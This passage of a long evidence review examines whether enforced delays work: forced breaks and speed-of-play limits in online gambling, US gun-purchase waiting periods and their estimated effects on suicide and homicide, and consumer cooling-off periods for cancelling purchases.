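The conversion is approximate because the percentages come from a difference-in-differences model, but the results fall on either side of the 6.5-minute median for all players, as expected. For 5-minute breaks, the same calculation gives about 48 seconds and 4.8 minutes.

Hopfgartner and colleagues conclude that long breaks had a stronger effect on hurried gamblers, whose pauses grew by a larger percentage. In minutes, though, unhurried gamblers' pauses grew about four times as much. Hurried gamblers typically bet again a little over three minutes after a 15-minute break ended. That is discouraging if hurried gamblers are the ones with a problem, as the researchers suspect, although they had no direct measure of problem gambling.

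More players logged out when the break was longer, and those who logged out stayed away longest. Their longer absence is weak evidence of the button's effect, because someone who clicks "logout" has probably already decided to stop.

When the trial ended and everyone went back to 90-second breaks, most of the effect disappeared. Only players who had had more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still stayed away significantly longer than before, by 66% for hurried players and 60% for the others. If they started from the typical pauses above, those increases amount to 7 and 50 seconds, respectively.

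A longer pause doesn't necessarily mean that players lose less money. Someone who comes back six minutes later and plays for as long as they had planned will lose about as much as before. Norsk Tipping also capped losses on its online games at 10,000 kroner (about $1,000) a month. The number of forced breaks jumped on 1 May, which Hopfgartner and colleagues attribute partly to heavy players returning once their monthly limits had reset. For a player who always reaches the cap, a break may only delay the losses until later in the month. But players were more likely to stop for the whole day when the break was longer, which is more useful than a few extra minutes away from the game.

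About 97% of players in every group were still gambling with Norsk Tipping after the trial, so the longer breaks didn't drive customers away permanently. But some players could have spent the fifteen minutes gambling on another company's website, which is also hard to rule out.

Norsk Tipping supplied the data, which are commercially sensitive and not public, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. Michael Auer, who works for the private company neccton, and his co-author Mark Griffiths, of Nottingham Trent University, also co-wrote the two other field studies of forced breaks discussed below. Such overlap is common in the field. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviewed 56 articles and two reports and noted that several came from the same operator and often from the same researchers. Catania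 works for Kindred Group, a gambling company. None of this is a reason to dismiss a large randomised trial, but it would be better if a separate team repeated it with another operator.

### Do breaks make people crave the game?

In *Breaks in Play* (2016), Blaszczynski and colleagues reported that a break could increase craving. They had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, followed by no break, a 3-minute break or an 8-minute break. Students reported more craving after a 3-minute break than after no break, and the most after an 8-minute break. If craving simply faded with time, it should have been lower after the longer break than after the shorter one.

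The students weren't playing for real money, and a quarter of an hour may be too short to put anyone in a trance. Hopfgartner and colleagues argue that the Norwegian results are evidence against increased craving, because gamblers with a stronger craving should have hurried back and bet more. But someone whose craving has grown after eight idle minutes may not hurry back if they have left the room. After a quarter of the 15-minute breaks in Norway, the player bet again within 72 seconds, and some of those players may well have spent the break waiting for it to end. As with anger, the effect of a break could depend a lot on whether people stay in front of the thing that provoked them.

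A planned experiment should help to separate these possibilities. *SAFESLOT* (di Palma, Bellezza and colleagues, 2026) will have about 200 students play a slot machine in virtual reality. One group will play without interruption, a second will have pauses with questions about their craving and chances of winning, and a third will see only a loading screen during the pauses. If breaks work by making people reflect, the questions should reduce craving more than the loading screen does.

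The other discouraging result comes from Norsk Tipping's video lottery terminals, which are gambling machines in public venues. Auer and colleagues (2019) studied 7,190 players, some of whom had a forced 90-second break after an hour. Over the next 24 hours, players who had the break spent more than those who didn't. The team's later papers differ on whether stakes also rose in the next session.

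Every player who reached an hour got the break, so the researchers could not compare them with players who had gone on for as long without one. They instead used similar sessions that had ended slightly earlier. Someone interrupted at 60 minutes may have meant to play all evening, and would probably have spent more over the next day than someone who chose to stop at 58, with or without a break. Auer and colleagues suspected that heavier gamblers were more likely to trigger the break, so their result is weak evidence that breaks do harm. The randomised trial doesn't have this problem, but it compared longer breaks with a 90-second one and had no group without a break.

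Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, called the evidence on forced breaks "mixed and inconclusive". Their review covers four studies of breaks, including the craving experiment and the terminal study, but omits the randomised Norwegian trial, so its verdict is probably slightly too pessimistic. It also includes a laboratory experiment by Parke and colleagues, in which a 3-minute break slowed the betting of 74 regular machine gamblers during long losing runs. That is encouraging because gamblers may be tempted to chase their losses during such runs.

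### An hour's break after ten deposits

An operator can also trigger a break when someone keeps adding money. In August 2021, the online gambling company Skillonnet began blocking its British customers for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) uses the company's data to compare the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it. During that time, 2,021 players made at least ten deposits in a day, some on more than one day.

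Before the change, 73% of those who made a tenth deposit made an eleventh the same day. Afterward, 32% did. The share who placed another bet that day fell from 99.9% to 55%.

The effect is much larger than in Norway, where the break was much shorter, but the study's design exaggerates it somewhat. People who put money into a gambling account nearly always bet with it at once, which is why the first figure is 99.9%. The new rule made them wait an hour after a tenth deposit, so someone who made that deposit at 11:30 p.m. couldn't bet with it until after midnight and counts as having stopped for the day, even if they were betting again at 12:31.

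The next day's figures fit this explanation. The share of players who deposited again was almost the same before the change (58%) and after it (59%), but the share who placed a bet rose from 66% to 71%. Players may have been betting the money from their tenth deposit, which the break had left in their accounts. Three weeks later, there was no significant difference in deposits, bets or session length between players who had been through the break and similar players from before the change. The break appears to have stopped a bad day from getting worse, which may be useful even if it does nothing to prevent another bad day.

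People who had lost the most before the break were not significantly more likely to deposit again that day. The next day, 45% of them deposited again, compared with 69% of those who had been winning. Auer and Griffiths suggest that gamblers may chase their winnings more than their losses. Alternatively, the biggest losers may have run out of money.

It isn't clear whether Skillonnet lost any customers because of the break. In the results, 163 of 333 players (49%) were still betting at Skillonnet about three weeks after a break, compared with 124 of 301 (41%) in the earlier period, so if anything a larger share stayed. Auer and Griffiths swap the two percentages in their discussion and conclude that the break reduced loyalty.

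The comparison isn't randomised, so anything else that changed in late August could have contributed. But the fall from 73% to 32% is large and began as soon as the break took effect. On the first full day, 22 of the 76 players who made ten deposits made an eleventh.

### Interrupting people to tell them something

Messages are less disruptive than forced breaks, so operators might prefer them if they worked as well. Auer and Griffiths describe an earlier study of about 50,000 online gamblers in which fewer than 1% of players stopped when a pop-up appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row. A redesigned pop-up that compared the player with other gamblers and recommended setting limits more than doubled that rate, but still fewer than 2% stopped.

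People can close a pop-up without reading it, so it may help to make them pay attention. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 trial in which Norsk Tipping randomly assigned 18,981 new casino customers to a 49-second video, a three-question quiz or nothing. The video and quiz were meant to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Some customers could skip the lesson, while others had to finish it before they could start a game or open another.

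Making the video compulsory before play got 98% of customers to finish it, compared with 7% when it was voluntary. But over the next 12 weeks, none of the groups gambled significantly less than customers who had seen nothing, and none made more use of tools such as spending limits. The operator supplied the data here as well, and funding for Nadia Arshad's work came from a research contract that the Karolinska Institute won by open tender. The researchers chose the outcomes themselves and registered their hypotheses in advance.

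This suggests that the effect of Norway's 15-minute break came from its length rather than from any message on the screen. But the lesson was given only once, in a customer's first days at the casino, so the result doesn't show that a compulsory pause is useless in the middle of a three-hour session.

### Does a slower game cost people less?

A regulator can add a few seconds to every bet instead of stopping play once an hour. This could reduce losses even if nobody calms down or reconsiders, because each bet costs the gambler money on average.

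On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, the house keeps an average of 1/37 of every bet. A gambler who stakes £2 every 21 seconds makes about 171 bets an hour, stakes £343 in total and loses £9.27 on average. At one bet every 89 seconds, the same gambler makes about 40 bets an hour, stakes £81 and loses £2.19 on average. To lose as much as before, they would have to play more than four times as long or raise their stakes more than fourfold.

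In the experiment reported in *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues gave 1,002 British adults who had played online roulette before £4 each to gamble with or keep. In one version of the game, players had to wait at least 60 seconds between spins. The actual gap averaged 89 seconds in the slow version and 21 seconds in the normal one, according to CQUniversity's *Research into online gambling behaviour informs UK government review* (2021).

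People with the slow game gambled less money because they made fewer spins, which outweighed any increase in the size of their bets. Players also spent more time gambling, as Riley and colleagues point out, though not enough to cancel out the savings. The extra time would matter to a regulator if gambling also did harm by leading people to neglect their jobs or families. People may also behave differently with £4 from a researcher than with their own wages, and participants couldn't take the £4 to a faster casino.

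Earlier experiments had less clear results. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed nine of them. In the largest, Sharpe and colleagues compared machines in real Australian gambling venues that allowed a bet every 3.5 seconds with machines that allowed one every 5 seconds. They found no significant difference among 779 gamblers in time spent, number of bets or money lost. In a Canadian laboratory, Ladouceur and Sévigny slowed a game from 5 seconds to 15. Their 43 participants played fewer games but didn't spend significantly less money or time.

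The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the delay. A gambler can easily make up for an increase from 3.5 to 5 seconds by playing a little longer, but Newall and colleagues added more than a minute. Many of the earlier experiments were also too small to detect anything but a large effect. One had only ten participants, all in treatment for problem gambling. They played 56 games when the result came after 2 seconds and 39 when it came after 10.

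A game's speed may affect problem gamblers more than other people. In a study by Linnet and colleagues, nine of 15 pathological gamblers kept playing a 2-second game until the experimenters told them to stop, compared with one of 15 other gamblers. Earlier work by Corr and Thompson found that problem gamblers who had to pause for five seconds between bets persisted no longer than anyone else. Harris and Griffiths note that the pause may have given them time to think or may just have made the game less enjoyable. Making the game less enjoyable might help someone who is trying to stop just as much as giving them time to think, but it is a problem for regulators because people who find a slow game dull can switch to a fast one.

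### Britain's speed limits

Since October 2021, each spin of an online slot game in Britain has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023), the regulator's own review, concludes that people played less intensely and that there were no harmful side effects.

The figures behind that conclusion are modest. The Gambling Commission used data from a sample of gambling businesses to compare the six months before the change with the six months after it.

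| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing more than £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The share of long sessions fell, but their number rose by about 6% because the total number of sessions grew even more. If that growth came from casual players who played for ten minutes, the share of long sessions would fall without any heavy gambler changing their behaviour. Losses fell only slightly. The Gambling Commission also found no significant change in people's ability to stick to their intended playing time, which is close to what a pause is supposed to improve.

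The assessment also can't separate the effect of speed from everything else that changed. On the same date, the regulator banned autoplay, which spins the reels without a fresh click, and "slam stops", which let players cut a spin short. It banned split-screen games and celebratory effects for "wins" smaller than the stake, and required games to show players their losses and time spent. Any of these changes could have shortened sessions. Many people already played more slowly than one spin every 2.5 seconds, so the speed limit didn't affect them.

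Other changes also made the before-and-after comparison less reliable. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that some companies had adopted many of the new features before the deadline, so the "before" data already included some of their effects. Some had voluntarily capped stakes, which the regulator thinks probably did more to reduce very large bets than the design rules did. Companies were also contacting more customers about their gambling, and COVID-19 was changing how people spent their evenings. The assessment has no comparison group of gamblers whom the rules didn't cover. The regulator could have created one by introducing the speed limit at different times for different companies.

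Britain extended the approach on 17 January 2025, when a five-second minimum took effect for other online casino games, including roulette and blackjack but not poker between players. The Gambling Commission explains in *Regulatory decisions* that these games are usually slower than slots but cost players £1.12 a minute, compared with about 32p for slots. Some respondents to its consultation thought five seconds was far too short and suggested 60, 72 or 144. The Commission replied that much slower games would be less enjoyable for everyone and could push gamblers toward other products.

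Five seconds is a very cautious minimum, even though displacement is a fair concern. The regulator's data showed that the average casino game already lasted longer, and the normal roulette game in the experiment by Newall and colleagues had 21 seconds between spins. The rule will slow only the fastest games, and the experimental evidence for delays of a second or two is weak. Newall's result supports a minimum of about a minute, which the regulator rejected.

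Measuring the rule's effect will be difficult for the same reasons as before. Other changes in the same package included a ban on autoplay for all online gambling and a requirement to show casino players how much time and money they have spent, according to the law firm Wiggin. A £5 limit on online slot stakes followed on 9 April 2025, and a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. Any of the new casino rules could explain a fall in roulette losses that year, while a rise could be due to slot players moving to roulette to place bets above the slot limits.

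## Do waiting periods for guns reduce deaths?

Waiting periods for guns last days instead of minutes, and researchers can use death records to compare how many people die with and without them. As of January 2024, some US states required waiting periods of 3 to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*.

### Why a few days could matter

More than half of US gun deaths are suicides, and few people survive a suicide attempt with a gun. The argument for a waiting period is that some suicidal crises are short. Someone who can't get a gun until next week may feel differently by then, or a relative may notice that something is wrong. People who survive a crisis usually don't die by suicide in the years that follow. *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed studies that followed people treated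 after harming themselves, and found that the great majority had not died by suicide nine years later.

Survivors of suicide attempts often describe very short crises. For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Simon, Swann and colleagues interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal attempts. About a quarter said less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues asked 82 patients how long before the attempt they had first thought of suicide in that episode. Nearly half said ten minutes or less.

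These interviews are weak evidence about how long a crisis lasts. People were recalling minutes of extreme distress, and it is hard to say when someone decided to attempt suicide if they had been thinking about it on and off for months. The interviews also leave out everyone who died, and therefore most people who used a gun.

A waiting period can help only if a crisis lasts long enough for someone to go and buy a gun but ends before they can collect it. The figures in minutes therefore aren't quite the relevant ones, since a person who acts within five minutes has no time to go to a gun shop.

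A waiting period also has little effect on people who already own a gun or live with someone who does. *Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (2020) followed 26.3 million adults for up to 12 years, and nearly 700,000 of them, less than 3%, acquired a first handgun in that time. So very few people are waiting for their first handgun in any given week. Among handgun owners, the risk of suicide by gun was highest immediately after they got one, even though California makes buyers wait ten days. But 52% of their gun suicides happened more than a year after the purchase, when a delay of a few days would have made no difference.

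A wait could still prevent some of those later deaths if the hassle leads people to give up on buying a gun. Even so, it would be surprising if a law that affects so few people at a time cut gun suicides by a third, and a few percent is more believable.

### What happened to suicides when the laws changed

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, applied the difference-in-differences method described earlier to every change in state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They found that waiting periods were associated with 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, depending on which other factors they adjusted for.

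The federal Brady Act provided a second test of waiting periods. From February 1994, it required background checks on handgun buyers and a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. This created new waiting periods in 19 states. The others already had one or could check buyers almost instantly. In November 1998, a national instant check replaced the federal wait, and many states dropped their own waiting periods.

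The Brady Act is useful for studying waiting periods because Congress imposed the wait, so state legislators couldn't have timed it in response to something else happening in their state. Some states had background checks without a wait, so Luca and colleagues could try to separate the effects of the two. They estimate that the Brady waits reduced gun suicides by 6%.

Their suicide result, though, doesn't hold up when they allow each state to have its own long-term trend. If gun suicides were already falling faster in the states that adopted waits, the simpler comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to the law. But adjusting for state trends can also remove a real effect, because an effect that builds up slowly looks a lot like a trend.

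Two studies use county data, which offer many more places to compare. *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) covers 1991 to 2019. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) goes back to 1959 and finds a larger effect. But every county in a state gets the law on the same day, so the number of independent policy changes remains small.

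Hadah and colleagues also summarize *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018), in which Edwards, Nesson and colleagues studied delays created by the Brady Act and by state laws, including delays from license or permit requirements.

| Study | Data | Estimated change in gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all law changes | States, 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act only | States, 1990–1998 | −6% |
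| Edwards and colleagues | States, Brady Act and state laws | −2% to −7% |
| Arnold and Priestley | Counties, 1991–2019 | −5% |
| Hadah and colleagues, adoption | Counties, 1959–2019 | −12% |
| Hadah and colleagues, repeal | Counties, 1959–2019 | +4.5% |

All six estimates point in the same direction, and most are in the single digits. But they aren't independent, because they are based on many of the same law changes and the same death records.

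They also define waiting periods differently. Luca and colleagues include states where a permit system delays both dealer and private sales. Hadah and colleagues count only explicit waiting periods and use Massachusetts as a comparison state, even though its licensing rules can delay a purchase considerably. If anything, that should make their estimate too small.

Two studies published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 seem to conflict on whether waiting periods are linked to fewer gun suicides. In April, Goh and colleagues reported that waiting periods were associated with 13% fewer gun suicides in state data from 1981 to 2024, according to Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent Firearm Suicides* (2026). In August, De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel's *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates* (2026) reported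 lower gun suicide rates with five of the eight laws it tested in 637 counties from 2000 to 2023. The five included handgun permits (−6.7%) and a minimum age of 21 for buying a handgun (−9.2%), but not waiting periods.

The county study does not show that waiting periods have no effect. It begins in 2000, after the Brady Act and the wave of repeals that followed, so it covers fewer changes in waiting periods. Permits also delay purchases, and a model that includes both laws may attribute some of the benefit of waiting to the permit. Still, the study is a reason to treat the 13% figure with caution. States with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns, and RAND (2026), a research organization that has reviewed gun policy for a decade, reports that 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with household gun ownership. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide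 Death in the United States* therefore disregards studies that only compare strict and lenient states at one point in time.

### Do people switch to another method?

A fall in gun suicides would save fewer lives if people used other means instead, and total suicides are the best check for this displacement. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Guns account for roughly half of US suicides, so if nobody switched, the total should fall by about 2.5%. The observed 2% fall is close enough to suggest that most of the people kept from gun suicide did not kill themselves another way, although both estimates are uncertain.

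Luca and colleagues are less sure. Some of their models suggest that part of the fall in gun suicides was offset by other suicides.

### Is the 12% estimate believable?

Hadah and colleagues report the largest effect among the studies in the table, and their paper deserves a closer look because its headline numbers are likely to be quoted. They compare ten states that adopted a waiting period with 13 that never had one. Their method first uses county-years without a waiting period to predict what would have happened in the adopting counties:

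predicted rate = the county's usual level + the general level that year

Suppose a county's gun suicide rate is usually 1 per 100,000 people below the average county's. If the average is 8.5 some years after the law takes effect, the county's predicted rate without the law is 7.5. If its actual rate is 6.6, the law's estimated effect is 0.9 fewer deaths per 100,000. The average estimated reduction across all counties that adopted the law was 0.92.

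Several checks support the result. Rates in the two groups of states had not clearly diverged before the laws changed. When the researchers pretended that each law had started five years early, they found no effect, and deaths from causes other than suicide didn't fall systematically after adoption. Other versions of difference-in-differences gave similar answers, but they use the same states, so they can't rule out that the adopting states changed in some other way at the same time. A legislature that introduces a waiting period may also pass a background check or spend more on mental health.

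The figures for other suicides suggest that something like this happened.

| Group | Gun suicides after adoption | Gun suicides after repeal | Other suicides after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −12% | +4.5% | +12.6% |
| Men | −11% | +4.6% | +12.8% |
| Aged 55 and over | −40% | −5.1% | +15.5% |
| White people | −37% | +2.8% | +13.3% |

A waiting period for guns has no obvious way of preventing suicides by other means. If people switch methods, repealing it should reduce those suicides, because guns become easier to get. Instead, their percentage increase was almost three times that of gun suicides. Something else was probably increasing suicides in the states that repealed their laws, and it could also account for the whole 4.5% rise in gun suicides.

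After adoption, suicides by other methods barely changed overall (up 0.6%), but they fell significantly among men, older adults and white people. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward. They suggest that other policies may have changed, that the law may have made people more aware of suicide, or that some people try to buy a gun first and the delay interrupts their crisis before they try another method. The last explanation is possible for a few people, but it would have to apply to many to explain the rise after repeal.

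The results for older adults and white people have a more basic problem. The paper reports that adoption prevented 14.4 gun suicides per 100,000 white people. But the average rate among white people in the adopting counties was only 12.6, so the reduction is larger than the entire rate. It also can't be squared with the overall result. If 80% of a county's residents are white, a fall of 14.4 among them would lower the county's overall rate by about 11.5:

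0.8 × 14.4 ≈ 11.5

The paper's estimate for everyone is 0.92. For people aged 55 and over, it reports a fall of 25 per 100,000, which is larger than the average of 18.6 in the adopting counties and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). Very small counties may be distorting these averages, since one death among 500 older residents is a rate of 200 per 100,000. In any case, the 37% and 40% figures shouldn't be used.

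A separate study gives reason to doubt that older people benefit most. According to Hadah and colleagues, *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) found that purchase delays had an effect mainly among younger people. That is a more plausible pattern if the law mainly affects people who don't yet own a gun.

The claim that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year is also misleading. It applies 0.92 per 100,000 to the entire 2019 US population of about 328 million, but only 17 states had a waiting period that year. Arnold and Priestley's estimate of the potential gain in the remaining states is much lower. Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025) quotes it as roughly 870 fewer gun suicides in 2019 if every state had adopted a waiting period.

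Waiting periods probably do reduce gun suicides overall, since studies with quite different designs find this effect. But the 12% estimate likely includes some benefit from other changes in those states, and a reduction closer to 5% fits better with the rest of the evidence.

### Would a longer wait save more lives?

If waiting periods work by giving a crisis time to pass, longer waits should prevent more deaths, at least up to a point. Hadah and colleagues estimate that each additional day reduces gun suicides by 0.063 per 100,000 people, or 0.74%. At that rate, a seven-day wait would prevent about 5% of gun suicides, in line with the other studies. A wait would have to last about 15 days to match the paper's main estimate, a reduction of 0.92 per 100,000, and no state required a wait that long in January 2024.

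The estimate is only marginally significant, and the subgroup results are again impossible. For white people, each day of waiting is estimated to prevent 4.12 suicides per 100,000, so a four-day wait would prevent about 16.5, which is more than the average of 16.1.

The method also can't show that longer waits reduce gun suicides more than shorter ones. It fits a straight line through all the states, including those with no wait. Suppose that any wait, whether two days or ten, reduces gun suicides by 5%. Days three to ten would then add nothing, but the line would still slope downward because the states with no wait would have no reduction. Hadah and colleagues call the result "direct evidence" of how waits work, but their description of it elsewhere as suggestive is the right one.

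It is better to treat short and long waits as different laws. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) models a 24-hour wait and a seven-day wait separately. A little evidence also suggests that a short wait can matter. Wisconsin dropped its 48-hour wait for handguns in 2015, and *Effects of Wisconsin's Handgun Waiting Period Repeal on Suicide Rates* (Oliphant, 2022) found that suicides rose afterward. But this is one state, and something else may have changed there.

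None of this identifies the best length, and every wait in these studies lasts at least a day.

### Living near a state without a wait

Arnold and Priestley found that waiting-period laws had no statistically significant effect on suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state without such a law. The reduction in suicides came from counties farther away.

The natural explanation is that people who face a waiting period where they live can drive an hour across the border and buy a gun the same day. By the same reasoning, about 130 of the estimated 870 prevented deaths would be in places that already have a waiting period, because residents could no longer avoid it by crossing the border.

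This explanation is plausible, but federal law generally prohibits dealers from handing a handgun to a resident of another state, and private sellers face a similar restriction. People who cross the border would therefore need to buy a rifle or shotgun, find a seller who breaks the law, or borrow a gun from someone they know. Some surely do, but counties near a border may also differ in other ways, such as how many households already own guns. Finding no significant effect in those counties also doesn't prove that there is none, particularly when researchers are looking for an effect of only about 5%.

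If displacement is the reason, an hour's drive was enough to defeat the waiting period, and opening another app takes much less effort.

### The evidence on homicide is weaker

Anger passes too, so a delay might also prevent killings. Luca and colleagues cite research by Card and Dahl, who found that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team unexpectedly loses. Someone who wants a gun while angry might not want it three days later.

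Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 17%, both over the full period and in the Brady years, or by about 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides without a gun didn't change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons. Unlike the suicide result, the gun homicide result holds when the model allows each state its own trend.

Still, cooling off alone seems unlikely to have such a large effect. For a delay of a few days to prevent 17% of gun homicides, about one in six would have to involve someone who had just bought the gun legally and would have given up on the killing if made to wait. A waiting period may also let a third party intervene, since it gives the police time to spot straw purchasers, who buy guns for people who aren't allowed to have them.

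The result also depends on how researchers classify the states. In an earlier study of the Brady Act, Ludwig and Cook (2000) found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues classify 16 states differently, mainly because some of the states that Ludwig and Cook treated as newly affected already had a wait or a background check. These corrections look reasonable, but the result is less secure because it depends on them. Edwards and colleagues, who studied many of the same law changes, also found no clear effect on homicide.

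Homicide is harder to study this way because rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and by different amounts in different states. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for everything that might have affected homicide rates, including policing, drug use and exposure to lead. The newer county studies of waiting periods look only at suicide.

### How reviewers have judged the evidence

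The evidence has improved over time. In a 2005 review of seven studies, Hahn and colleagues could not determine whether waiting periods worked because the results were inconsistent or statistically insignificant, according to Public Health Law Research.

By 2020, RAND had rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and homicides as "moderate". According to The Trace (2020), this meant that at least two studies supported the conclusion and none contradicted it. The rating therefore described how consistent the studies were, and a law with a small effect could receive it.

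RAND published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, on January 29, 2026. It covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. In its announcement, RAND says it is more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, and doesn't mention a change for waiting periods. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that considers the review biased, says in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* that one of the review's main findings is that waiting periods reduce homicides and suicides. The review came out before the paper by Hadah and colleagues and both of the *JAMA Network Open* studies.

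The evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides seems weaker than the evidence that they reduce suicides. Several research teams support the suicide finding, and the size of the effect is plausible, while the homicide finding rests much more heavily on one paper.

### Waiting periods in court

Opponents argue that a wait can leave someone defenseless against an immediate threat. According to GVPedia's *Research Rewind*, a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* looked for such cases among first-time handgun buyers in California from 2004 to 2021 and found no homicides during the ten-day wait. Giffords, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, says the study covered nearly one million buyers and that its finding undercuts the opponents' argument.

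The zero is less impressive than it sounds. At an ordinary homicide rate of about 5 per 100,000 people a year, a million people would suffer between one and two homicides in ten days:

1,000,000 × (5 / 100,000) × (10 / 365) ≈ 1.4

Finding none is therefore unsurprising for people at average risk. It suggests that buyers as a group were not in much greater danger than everyone else. It can't rule out that some individuals needed a gun sooner, and it doesn't cover assaults that the victim survived.

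Courts are mostly judging waiting periods by historical tradition rather than by whether they reduce deaths. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a law that restricts conduct protected by the Second Amendment has to be consistent with the country's history of gun regulation. Judges don't weigh the lives it saves against the burden on buyers, so a waiting period could prevent hundreds of suicides and still be unconstitutional.

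In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in *Ortega v. Grisham* that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violated the Second Amendment, and a later order also went against the law. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to Maine's 72-hour wait. The legal status of waiting periods elsewhere remains unsettled, because the Court does not rule on whether a law is constitutional when it declines a case.

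## Do cooling-off periods and payment delays protect consumers?

Consumer law usually gives buyers a cooling-off period after the sale, whereas gun laws make buyers wait before they receive the gun. Someone who signs a contract for new windows will get them unless they cancel, so the right to cancel helps only people who use it.

### Where the right to cancel came from

The US rule grew out of complaints about door-to-door selling, where customers are at home and can't walk away as they could in a store. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, quotes a camera company's script that gives a cost as $9.97 a year and then, a few friendly sentences later, as $9.97 a month. Witnesses at government hearings described salesmen who posed as survey takers and stayed until the householder signed just to get rid of them.

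Since 1974, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has given Americans three business days to cancel most purchases they make at home. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 already gave borrowers three days to back out of many loans secured on their homes. The House of Representatives had passed a version that would have required lenders to disclose their terms three days before the deal, in effect creating a waiting period. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel afterward, without explaining why in their report.

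The European Union is more generous, generally giving people who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep 14 days to withdraw. For goods, the period starts on delivery, so buyers can inspect what they bought, which helps even if they were calm when they ordered it. Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell through a website or app have also had to provide a clearly labeled function for withdrawing online. This should help people who want to cancel but are put off by the hassle, though it does little for people who never reconsider.

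### How often do buyers cancel?

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, with some gyms and debt management firms. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of the 155, 35% said no customer ever canceled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that a tenth or more of their customers canceled.

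Cancellations were more common when sellers also told customers about the right out loud.

| Share of customers who canceled | Sellers who gave only written notice | Sellers who also mentioned the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% |
| Some, but under 1% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% or more | 20% | 43% |

The bottom row exaggerates the difference. Eleven sellers, all of whom mentioned the right, gave vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%. If "very few" meant under 1%, the 43% would fall to about 33%. The top row doesn't have this problem, and its gap is large.

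Sellers also chose whether to mention cancellation, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. A contractor who reads the whole contract aloud, for example, probably gives customers more reasons to hesitate. But some sellers believed that talking about cancellation encourages it. One said they avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation."

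Almost nine in ten of the businesses that Sovern's team called didn't take part in the survey, and those with something to hide were presumably the least likely to. The survey also missed traditional door-to-door sellers, who had nearly disappeared by then. Older studies of such sellers also found that few customers canceled. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, no respondents had used the cooling-off rule to cancel a purchase. In another survey that year, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers canceled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

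### Why so few people use it

Some buyers don't know they can cancel. Many people sign contracts without reading them, so they miss a notice at the bottom of the last page. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in the 1981 consumer survey, 80% of buyers said the seller had told them about the right to cancel before they agreed to the purchase.

Most of those buyers also liked what they had bought, or hadn't yet been able to judge it. About 82% of them received the item only after the three days were over. A salesperson's influence may wear off in an evening, but buyers can't find out that a vacuum cleaner is useless before it arrives.

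Attachment also discourages buyers from canceling. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave some people mugs and others candy bars, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had. Other researchers found a similar effect when people held only a coupon for a restaurant. So a buyer may start to feel that the new windows are theirs before they arrive.

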